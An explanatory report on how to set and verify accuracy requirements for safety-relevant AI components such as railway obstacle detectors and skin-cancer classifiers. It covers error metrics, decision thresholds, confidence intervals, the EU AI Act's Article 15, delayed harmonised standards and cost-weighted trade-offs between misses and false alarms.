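# Setting and verifying accuracy requirements for high-risk AI components, including requirements above human performance

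## What an accuracy requirement for a safety-relevant AI component consists of

An accuracy requirement for an AI component states how often the component may err, in which ways and under which conditions, and how strong the evidence for this must be. An AI component is the part of a larger system whose output comes from a trained model, a program that learned its task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers now use such components where people's safety depends on the output, for instance to detect a pedestrian in front of a car or a tumour in a scan. None of these components is free of errors, and the US National Academies concluded in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that perception built with machine learning will never be perfect and that system design has to allow for this. Someone must therefore decide which errors are acceptable and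 write the decision down in a form that a tester can check.

### A camera on a train

A driverless train with a camera at the front, for example, has to detect people on the track to avoid hitting them. Several layers lie between the camera image and a collision, and the answer to "how accurate is it?" is different at each layer.

The model receives one image, draws boxes around anything that resembles a person and gives each box a score between 0 and 1. The component is the model plus the ordinary software around it, which compares the score with a cut-off, follows a person from one image to the next and sends a warning to the train. The train also has brakes, speed control and usually other AI components. For example, the driverless regional train in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) has a separate model that only marks which pixels of the image are track. Whether anyone gets hurt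 also depends on things outside the train, such as whether the person steps aside.

Trains with obstacle detection already run in trials. *D38.4* (Europe's Rail, 2026) describes one that encountered buffer stops and other trains and consistently stopped at or beyond a preset distance of 15 m. This result measures the performance of the whole train. It would be the same whether the model missed the obstacle in one image out of a thousand or one out of three, as long as the train stopped in time.

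Errors in images are a poor guide to danger for the same reason. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) sorted perception errors on two driving datasets by how hard the car would have to brake or swerve because of them, or how much speed it would lose unnecessarily. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the paper's chosen thresholds for a critical error.

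### Hits, misses and the decision threshold

Suppose testers collect 1,000 ten-second clips from the train's camera. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In 100 clips a person is on the track, and in the other 900 the track is clear. For each clip the component either warns or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Person on the track (100 clips) | Track clear (900 clips) |
|---|---|---|
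| Warning | 95 hits | 18 false alarms |
| No warning | 5 misses | 882 correct rejections |

The basic metrics are fractions of this table:

- Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the component finds: 95/100 = 95%. The miss rate is the remainder, 5%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone: 882/900 = 98%. The false alarm rate is the remainder, 2%.
- Precision is the share of warnings that are right: 95/113 = 84%.
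- Statistical accuracy is the share of all clips that it gets right: (95 + 882)/1,000 = 97.7%. The adjective is needed because the EU's AI Act uses "accuracy" in a wider sense.

Statistical accuracy, the number people quote most readily, is close to useless for a safety function. A component that never gave a warning would score 90% on these clips. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about melanoma, which is so rare that a system could score very high by always answering "no melanoma". Precision has a related weakness because it depends on how common real cases are. If only one clip in 10,000 showed a person, which is probably still more than on a real railway, the example component would produce about 200 false alarms for every correct warning.

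The yes or no in the table comes from the decision threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as a person. Moving it changes every number:

| Decision threshold | Misses (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Sensitivity | Specificity | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 90 | 99% | 90% | 90.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 18 | 95% | 98% | 97.7% |
| 0.7 | 12 | 3 | 88% | 99.7% | 98.5% |

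All three rows use the same model. At a lower threshold, the component detects more people but also causes more unnecessary train stops. Statistical accuracy is highest in the bottom row, where the component misses twelve people.

The required level is the performance a component must reach to be accepted. It is easy to confuse with the decision threshold, a setting that engineers can change quickly. The component must reach the required level at whatever threshold they choose. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents both for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. Its developers allowed at most 0.1% false positives per image, then chose a threshold of 0.448 to keep the model within that limit with some margin. At the same threshold, the model also had to miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.

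### Per image, per encounter, per hour

Tests of a model usually measure errors per image. For the person on the track, the relevant rate is errors per encounter, where an encounter is the train's whole approach and may include a hundred camera images. Safety assessments mostly use errors per hour of operation. These three rates can differ by many orders of magnitude, and converting between them requires information that image tests do not provide.

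A single missed image rarely matters. In the driving scenario of *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the software that uses the detector's output loses track of a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more cause a crash. If the detector missed one image in ten and the misses were independent, fourteen in a row would have a probability of 10⁻¹⁴. That figure is not credible, because whatever hides a person in one image, such as an odd posture or a dark coat, is still there a tenth of a second later.

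A detector's miss rate per image does not by itself show whether it meets a limit on failures per hour. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes a test of a detector that should halt a robot arm when someone comes near. The limit was fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. On a deliberately hard set of 2,520 images, the detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled persons, about 25%. The paper observes that 0.25⁹ is below 10⁻⁵, so combining nine consecutive images would meet the limit if the images were statistically independent. Its examples of failure, a person bending to tie a shoe and another half hidden behind a box, suggest that they are not. Even with perfect independence, 0.25⁹ is a failure rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per sequence of nine images, not per hour, so three people walking up to the robot each hour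 would be enough to exceed the limit.

Getting from encounters to hours requires knowing how often encounters happen. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, use a simple product for driverless freight trains:

dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × probability of a miss per encounter

Gleirscher and colleagues assume two encounters a day, counting both obstacles and periods of degraded images. The hypothetical detector, with its 5% miss rate, would then miss an encounter every 240 hours on average. A detector that missed 1 encounter in 1,000 would miss one every 12,000 hours, or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. That is about 800 times the rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour that they treat as tolerable.

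False alarm rates need the same conversion. An hour holds 360 ten-second clips, so a false alarm rate of 2% means about seven needless warnings an hour. A specificity of 98% is therefore too low, because a train that brakes needlessly about every eight minutes will not stay in service long.

An accuracy requirement for the model can also be derived from a limit for the whole vehicle. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) does this for a lane-keeping car. The probability that the car leaves the safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this, the paper derives that the car's estimate of its sideways position may be off by more than 0.66 m for at most 143 images in a row. It then requires the model to have a classification accuracy of at least 88.9% per image. A very strict hourly limit for the vehicle can therefore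 correspond to a rather loose per-image limit for the model. The last step is poorly supported, though, because the paper's own analysis of how errors persist gave a requirement of 97.3%. The paper settles on the lower figure after allowing for other safeguards and test results, without showing how much each contributed.

### What a confidence interval says

The hypothetical detector found 95 of 100 people. With another 100 clips of the same kind, it might have found 92 or 98. A confidence interval expresses this chance variation as a range. For 5 misses in 100 encounters, the 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. For 50 misses in 1,000 encounters, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. The "95%" means that if testers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

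Published figures often look more precise than they are. Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, cite an analysis of accident data which found that drivers can avoid 28.43% of collisions in good visibility, but the 95% interval is 15.70% to 39.80%.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It does not widen when labels are wrong or when the test clips are unrepresentative, for example because they were all filmed in June. Its calculation also treats cases as independent, so a thousand images of one person crossing the track once count as a thousand cases, although the evidence they provide is much closer to that of one.

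### The five parts of a requirement

A complete requirement specifies the metric, the required level, the operating conditions, the reference answers and the confidence demanded. If any of these is missing, two honest testers can examine the same component and disagree about whether it passes.

The metric specifies which errors are counted and over what unit, such as an image or a clip. SMIRK's developers counted false positives per image because any image contains endless places where no person is standing, which makes a count of correct rejections meaningless. The train example avoids this problem by using a single yes or no per clip. SMIRK's developers also set a rule for sequences, which is closer to measuring performance per encounter with a pedestrian. In 99% of all runs of five consecutive images, the component may miss a pedestrian in no more than one of the five.

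The National Academies describe the required accuracy level for a component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting data, the resulting error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. For example, a train with a second, independent sensor can use a less accurate camera.

Operating conditions are the places, weather, users, equipment and cases for which the component is approved. SMIRK's are limited to rural single-lane roads, clear daytime weather, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. Someone lying on the road is outside these conditions, so the 7% limit on misses doesn't cover a failure to detect that person.

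Reference answers are the answers that count as correct when testers score the component. They are the part of a requirement that is easiest to leave out. Shahbeigi and colleagues' template has slots for context, condition, metric, acceptance criteria, number of inputs, probability of failure and confidence, but none for reference answers. For a track camera, the reference answers are typically boxes around people. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,205 images from a railway test centre with 33,556 such boxes.

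Developers also have to choose how to score a detection against a reference box. SMIRK's developers accepted a detection only if the area shared by the model's box and the reference box was at least half of the total area the two covered. In one image the overlap was 0.3, so the detection counted as a false positive, although there was a pedestrian and braking would have been right. A single stray pixel had probably made the reference box too large. Human labelling can also be inconsistent. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) cites an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. That figure may not carry over to labelling people on a track, but "person on the track" also has unclear cases, such as a worker leaning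 over the rail from the side.

The confidence demanded says how much room for bad luck the test may leave. With all five parts in place, a requirement for the train's detector could read like this:

> On open track, in daylight, with visibility of at least 500 m and at speeds of up to 60 km/h, the detector shall miss at most 1 in 1,000 encounters with a person standing, sitting or lying on the track. A miss is an encounter in which the detector has given no warning by the time the train is 250 m away. Position logs from satellite receivers that the test staff wear shall determine whether a person was on the track. The test shall demonstrate with 95% confidence that the detector meets the 1 in 1,000 limit.

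The 250 m leave a margin over the roughly 155 m that a train braking at 0.9 m/s² needs to stop from 60 km/h. The level of 1 in 1,000 is a placeholder and, judging by the hourly calculation above, may be far too lenient for a train without other safeguards. The 100 encounters in the invented test could not demonstrate even this level, because a run with no misses would still be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 3%. A second requirement must limit false alarms, say to one in 100 hours, because a detector that warned all the time would easily meet the requirement on misses.

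### Where people come in

That requirement includes no comparison with a human driver. Human performance is only one possible basis for the required level. Tagiew and Balaji explain that European railway law accepts three ways of showing that a risk is acceptable: following codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one that has proved itself in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. A train driver can serve as the similar system, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that someone then has to choose between the average person and the best one. Whichever yardstick applies, people also label much of the test data and catch the machine's errors. When ProRail (2023), which manages the Dutch rail network, and its partners tested an automated freight locomotive between 2020 and 2022, a driver was always on board to intervene. SMIRK's developers also relied on the driver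 in their hazard analysis. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake, and needless braking as hardly controllable. On a driverless train, the rating for missed people no longer holds, and the same miss rate becomes more dangerous.

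## What the rules require, and what they leave to the provider

The sample requirement for the train's detector allowed at most 1 miss in 1,000 encounters. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not set such a figure. It requires the provider, the organisation that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, to choose an accuracy level and justify it. The Act's accuracy rule does not apply directly to trains, cars or industrial robots, so the provider's duty also depends on the product.

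### Article 15 and the articles around it

The accuracy duty covers "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 15, such a system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must state the levels of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. On accuracy, that is nearly all. The remaining paragraphs concern faults, feedback loops and attacks, apart from one that tells the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. (Human oversight has its own article, Article 14.)

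Under Recital 74, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". These two criteria can require different levels. If the best established track cameras missed 5% of people, like the hypothetical detector, such a camera would match the state of the art but still be far too dangerous as a driverless train's only safeguard.

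The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which asks the European standards bodies to work out the technical details, uses "state of the art" to mean capability that the field accepts as good practice. This need not include research that is still experimental, so a record result in a laboratory does not by itself raise the required accuracy.

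Under Article 9, on risk management, the provider of a camera that is as good as any other but still too dangerous has to reduce the remaining risk until it is acceptable. The sensible reading of the two articles together is that good practice sets a minimum, and the provider may have to exceed it if the risk is too high. If nobody can yet build a better camera, the provider needs other safeguards or a less dangerous use. No court has ruled on this reading, because the articles do not apply yet.

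Article 9 also requires the provider to test a system before it goes on sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined beforehand and suited to the intended purpose. These thresholds are required levels, not decision thresholds. If the metrics could be defined afterwards, a provider in the invented test of the train's detector could have looked at the results, chosen statistical accuracy as the metric, and advertised 98.5% for the setting that missed twelve people out of 100. But Article 9 does not require the provider to submit the metrics to anyone before the test, so an assessor has to rely on the provider's own dated documents to check that the metrics came first.

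Annex IV requires those documents to include the metrics, an explanation of why they suit the system, the main characteristics of the test data, and signed and dated test reports. The provider must also give the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for specific people or groups on whom the system will be used.

Accuracy for one group can differ greatly from overall accuracy. Suppose a skin-cancer classifier is tested on 100 patients with melanoma, 90 with light skin and 10 with dark skin, and finds 94 of the melanomas. It could have found 87 of the 90 and 7 of the 10, a sensitivity of 97% for light skin and 70% for dark skin. With only ten cases, though, the 95% confidence interval for that 70% runs from 35% to 93%. Annex IV sets no minimum number of cases per group, so a provider can report the required figure and still know very little about how well the classifier works for patients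 with dark skin.

### What "accuracy" means here

The Act does not define accuracy. The closest thing to an official definition is in the Commission's standardisation request, where accuracy means the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, which is only one of several possible metrics.

Statistical accuracy and accuracy in the Commission's sense can rank the same two products differently. Suppose 100 of 10,000 skin photographs show a melanoma. Classifier A finds 20 melanomas and raises 30 false alarms, so its statistical accuracy is 98.9%. Classifier B finds 95 and raises 495 false alarms, so its statistical accuracy is 95%. A's provider can truthfully print the higher number in the instructions for use. In the Commission's sense, however, A is far less accurate, because its task is to find melanomas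 and it misses four out of five.

The ICCL, an Irish civil liberties organisation, credits the Commission with addressing this problem but still considers the word misleading. That seems right, because a deployer who reads "accuracy: 98.9%" in a manual will not have the standardisation request at hand. Recital 74 helps a little, since it urges providers to avoid misleading statements in this information.

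The request also leaves the choice of accuracy metrics and levels to providers. The standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" them, so the Commission did not ask the standards bodies for a general table of minimum accuracy levels. However, "where justified", a standard is to include metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against "suitably defined levels".

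### Which law a component comes under

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, which picks people out of a crowd by their faces. Annex III does not include systems that only confirm that a traveller is the person in the passport. A system is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, and those laws require a third-party conformity assessment (an outside check before sale).

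*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed much of this. The presidents of the European Parliament and the Council signed it on 8 July 2026, the Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

Under the revised definition of a safety component, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. According to the preamble, the provider determines that purpose. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of areas such as convenience, efficiency or quality control.

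This narrows the definition less than the preamble suggests. The definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, and the paragraph right after the exclusion repeats the point for health and safety. For example, software that learns to drive a train with less electricity is a safety component if a fault in it could make the train run past a red signal, even though its provider intends it to save power, which sounds like performance optimisation. The change mostly helps providers whose products can fail without hurting anyone, and they now have to show this.

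The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, which lists product laws. Article 15 applies directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, such as trains, cars and aircraft, and Article 15 is not one of them. The EU's lawmakers expect the laws for these sectors to adopt matching requirements "in due course".

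| Component | Where the accuracy duty is | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | Article 15 (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Skin-cancer classifier sold as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Article 15 (Annex I, Section A) | 2 August 2028 |
| Person detector that halts a robot arm | Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it (Section B) | by 2 August 2028 |
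| Track camera on a driverless train, or pedestrian detector in a car | rail or vehicle law, once it takes over the requirements (Section B) | no date in the AI Act |

For machinery, the Commission must add the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that it adopts itself. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, and keep a consistent level of protection. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published by EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations, not removing them, but notes that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027. From then until the delegated acts apply, the maker of a robot arm with a person detector must meet the regulation's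 general health and safety requirements, but not the AI-specific ones.

Even in Section A, Article 15 may not apply in full. By 2 August 2027 the Commission has to specify where it can limit particular duties in Articles 9 to 15 because the product law already gives equal or better protection. Medical device manufacturers therefore can't yet be sure which parts of Article 15 will bind them in 2028.

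The two dates in the table are later than originally set, by sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I. A provider that lawfully put even one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A classifier launched in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale for years without an Article 15 accuracy level. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

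### Standards that do not exist yet

EU product law normally relies on harmonised standards to spell out what words like "appropriate" require. Private standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

The harmonised standards for AI are late. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to a timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. By then, one harmonised standard had been published, on quality management, and the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had already adopted an exceptional measure in October 2025 to save time. If the national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, the two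 bodies skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition of a standard may therefore be published with known objections unresolved.

The plan for the accuracy standard has changed since work began. Accuracy and robustness were originally going to share one document, prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). DIN, the German standards institute, gives 15 May 2025 as the project's start in its entry *AI trustworthiness framework*, and ISS, the Serbian institute, closed the comment period on the draft on 6 January 2026. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency and included no general standard on accuracy among the major projects. DIN now lists separate projects for accuracy (prEN 18229-4) and robustness (prEN 18229-5), which both began on 4 August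 2026.

The project for the standard that is supposed to explain "accuracy", the central word in Article 15, is four months old. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven months after the project began. According to the description in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy that are "not specific to any particular sector". Because it has to cover both skin-cancer classifiers and face recognition, it is unlikely to contain a miss rate for either.

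Some product laws in Section A let a manufacturer assess its own product, without an outside body, if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer with a high-risk AI system may use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems, including accuracy. If neither exists for accuracy by August 2028, these manufacturers will not be able to use that option.

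### What a metrics standard settles

CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a partly public draft standard numbered prEN 18281, covers evaluation methods for computer vision, so it is directly relevant to cameras. Its drafters submitted it for enquiry in March 2026. It defines about forty metrics, from precision to measures of how well a system follows a moving object. For the most basic ones, including statistical accuracy, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), it refers to a new edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 4213, which was still under development in July 2026. The current edition, from 2022, covers only classification. For robustness, the draft refers to prEN 18229-2, a number that has since been reassigned to transparency.

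The draft's metrics give "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" and do not, on their own, guarantee stable performance everywhere the system may operate. For example, a good score on clips filmed in June may not hold for clips filmed in other months. The drafters also reject using one metric for all tasks and tell users to choose and weigh metrics according to the intended use and the consequences of errors.

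Neither the scope nor the metric definitions contain a required level. The draft is meant to include information on the typical range of values for each task, to help users interpret a result. But if most detectors miss 5% of pedestrians, a 5% miss rate is typical whether or not it is acceptable.

Following the draft to the letter can even favour the more dangerous setting. One of its metrics, detection accuracy, divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. The draft recommends it for cases where reliable localisation is crucial and gives the detection of all pedestrians in autonomous driving as an example. Here is the same formula applied to the three thresholds in the invented train test, with each clip counted as one object:

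| Decision threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99 | 1 | 90 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 18 | 81% |
| 0.7 | 88 | 12 | 3 | 85% |

The setting that misses twelve people scores highest because the formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. The formula is not faulty, but the two errors are not equally serious on a railway, and someone has to state this before the test.

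A standard of this kind is still useful because a common definition makes two providers' figures for detection accuracy comparable, provided they used similar test data. But each provider has to determine the required level of accuracy itself.

### Three regulatory styles

Article 15 represents one of three styles in which rules can deal with the required level:

- Justify your own level: the provider of a skin-cancer classifier decides on, say, 95% sensitivity and documents why this is appropriate.
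- Meet a stated number: the robot-arm detector that Kurzidem and colleagues describe had to stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the ceiling for the lowest safety integrity level in functional safety standards.
- Match a human reference: under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

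In practice the styles mix, because a provider who has to justify a level under Article 15 will often borrow a number from a functional safety standard or measure how well doctors do. If the rules state a number, the rule-makers may have chosen it badly, but everyone can see it and argue about it. If the rules refer to human performance, the dispute is about which people to measure and under which conditions. If providers justify their own levels, each may set a different one and record its reasons in a separate file.

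### Should the law name a number?

The AI Act is too broad for a single accuracy figure to make sense. Even for one task, a figure is hard to set, because the accuracy a train's camera needs depends on the rest of the train. To write "at most 1 miss in 1,000" into the Act, lawmakers would have had to assume a design, a speed and a rate of encounters, and the figure would have been too strict for some trains and far too lenient for others. It would also have become outdated, because the state of the art changes every year and the Act took three years to go from proposal to publication.

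The open wording also follows a tradition. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the European Commission pointed out that since 1985 the EU's lawmakers have confined themselves to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards. This is reasonable when the details are technical, as with the wall thickness of a pressure vessel, which is mostly a question for engineers.

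Measurement cannot settle how many missed melanomas are acceptable. A classifier with a lower decision threshold might find three more melanomas in 10,000 photographs but send 500 more healthy people for a biopsy, and whether that is a good trade is a value judgement. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that choices about accuracy that look technical involve such judgements, and that the open wording leaves them to providers. Providers are also under uneven pressure, because customers notice false alarms every day and complain about them, whereas a missed cancer may come to light a year later in another hospital. A company that listens to its customers will therefore tend to drift towards too many misses, even without bad intent.

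Leaving the decision to a standards committee would only move the problem. The Commission reviews finished standards and sends officials to the meetings as observers, but in the same reply it stated that it has no power to interfere with the technical content, as long as a standard follows EU procedure and matches the law. It described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity based on consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the inquiry, argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards. It wants the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings published. When the group asked for the affiliations, the Commission said it held no documents showing them.

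The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. Two days later, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, nevertheless called on the Commission to improve transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If a committee writes a miss rate into a standard, people will reasonably want to know who its members were.

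The open wording is right for the Act itself, but it is much harder to defend if nothing more specific is set for a particular use. A standard for skin-cancer classifiers, or for face recognition at a given kind of site, could set a level and its operating conditions, and most of the objections to putting a number in the law would not apply. The Commission's request allows for such standards. A smaller fix would be to make providers explain the level to the deployer. The instructions for use must contain the level and the metrics, but the explanation of why the metrics are suitable belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for authorities and assessors. Annex IV does not explicitly require the provider to explain why the level itself is good enough. A hospital may therefore be told that a classifier finds 95% of melanomas, but not why the provider considered 95% sufficient.

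## Choosing which errors to count and how to weigh them

A provider that advertises 95% sensitivity for melanoma has already decided that missed melanomas are what counts. The AI Act requires it to justify that choice of metric, and a simple procedure yields the justification:

1. List every way in which the component's output can be wrong.
2. Write down what happens to people after each error.
3. For each harm, pick a metric that gets worse when the harm gets worse.
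4. Keep separate metrics for separate harms.

### From errors to harms

Melanoma detection suits the procedure well because hospitals already act on AI output. NICE evaluates treatments for the British health service, and its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) covers a system called DERM. Staff photograph a suspicious mole or patch of skin (a lesion) through a magnifying lens. If DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent cancer pathway. A dermatologist reviews any case that DERM labels cancer or pre-cancer. Only about 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be skin cancer.

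| Error | What follows | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma labelled benign | Treatment starts late, perhaps too late | Sensitivity for melanoma |
| Basal cell carcinoma, a slow-growing cancer, labelled benign | Treatment starts late, but the delay is seldom fatal | Sensitivity for that cancer |
| Harmless mole labelled cancer | Worry, an extra review, perhaps a biopsy | False alarm rate |
| Melanoma labelled as another cancer | A dermatologist still sees the case | Count of mix-ups |
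| No answer possible | The patient needs another kind of assessment | Share of lesions assessed |

The last row is easy to forget. According to the manufacturer's data, DERM cannot assess about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway, for example because hair covers them or they are under a nail. A sensitivity figure for the other three quarters leaves these lesions out.

Without a list of the errors that matter, a dangerous error can be counted as a correct answer. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026) reviewed eleven clinical studies in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*. Nine of the studies sorted lesions only into melanoma and everything else, so a squamous cell carcinoma, which can also kill, would count as correctly classified if the answer was "not melanoma", even if the patient then went home untreated. Another study counted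 patients instead of lesions, so a patient with two melanomas counted as a success if the test found either of them.

### What the usual metrics reveal and hide

Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection*, a report for NHS England, analysed 33,693 lesions that DERM had assessed, of which 835 were melanomas. A program that always answered "not melanoma" would be right in 97.5% of these cases. If one lesion in 1,000 were a melanoma, it would be right in 99.9%.

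Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues open their paper with an app advertised as having "99.8% accuracy". The news headline they cite is about ruling out cancer, so the figure is probably a negative predictive value, the share of "benign" answers that are right. Edge Health gives the same figure for DERM on melanoma. At the prevalence in Edge Health's sample, a useless program that always answers "benign" would score 97.5% on this metric too. The difference is clearer in missed melanomas per 1,000 all-clears, which would be 2 for DERM and 25 for the useless program.

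The two invented classifiers from the discussion of Article 15, tested on 10,000 photographs with 100 melanomas, show how the other metrics behave:

| | Always "benign" | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (of 100) | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 0 | 30 | 495 |
| Statistical accuracy | 99.0% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% | 16% |
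| F1 | 0% | 27% | 28% |

Sensitivity immediately shows that the useless program is useless. But a program that always answered "melanoma" would have a sensitivity of 100%, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate. DermaSensor is a device that US regulators authorised for family doctors. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* reports that it had a sensitivity of 95.5% in its main trial and a specificity of only 20.7% to 32.5%, which means it flagged at least two thirds of the harmless lesions.

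Precision matters to the doctors who handle the alarms, but it doesn't measure misses. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* found that, at a hospital in north-west England, the AI system DERM had higher sensitivity than dermatologists (95.3% against 88.5%) but lower precision (46.5% against 62.1%). Either comparison alone would mislead readers about which was better.

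F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

This formula gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, so A and B score almost the same, although A misses 80 melanomas and B misses 5. With a variant called F2, which gives a miss four times the weight of a false alarm, A scores 22% and B scores 48%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object that outsiders can't easily work out afterwards which values went into such scores.

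The area under the ROC curve does not depend on a decision threshold. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random melanoma gets a higher score than a random harmless mole. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The area is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, but very different models can have the same area. Suppose model C scores 95 of the 100 melanomas above every harmless mole and the other five below every harmless mole. Model D scores all 100 melanomas above 95% of the harmless moles and below the remaining 5%. Both areas are 0.95, but finding every melanoma would produce 495 false alarms with D and require flagging everybody with C.

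### Putting a cost on each error

A cost-weighted metric states openly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm:

expected cost per case = miss rate × prevalence × cost of a miss + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the disease is present. For ranking two detectors, only the ratio of the weights given to a miss and a false alarm matters, so a false alarm can have a weight of 1.

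One of the studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed included 59 melanomas and 150 other lesions. An AI system had a sensitivity of 88.1% and a specificity of 78.8%, compared with 96.6% and 29.3% for the dermatologists. The AI system missed 7 melanomas and raised about 32 false alarms, while the dermatologists missed 2 melanomas and raised about 106 false alarms. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the AI system's expected loss per lesion is 0.119 × 0.282 × 10 + 0.212 × 0.718 × 1 = 0.49.

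| Cost of a miss (false alarm = 1) | AI system | Dermatologists | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.60 | AI system |
| 15 | 0.66 | 0.65 | nearly equal |
| 50 | 1.83 | 0.99 | dermatologists |

The order reverses when a miss is counted as just under 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, because the study counted their advice to remove a lesion as a diagnosis of melanoma, which artificially lowered their specificity. The turning point also depends on prevalence, and 28% of the lesions in this study were melanomas. At the 2.5% in Edge Health's sample, the same error rates would favour the AI system until a miss was about 230 times as bad as a false alarm, because far more of the lesions would be harmless ones that could cause false alarms. The calculation therefore needs the prevalence at the place of use and has to be repeated if that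 prevalence changes.

Nobody can measure the cost ratio. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that using one assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists dispute. This is a good reason not to hide the ratio inside a score, but leaving it out does not avoid the trade-off. Choosing classifier B over classifier A means accepting 465 more false alarms to find 75 more melanomas, so anyone who prefers A has in effect decided that finding one more melanoma is not worth about six more false alarms.

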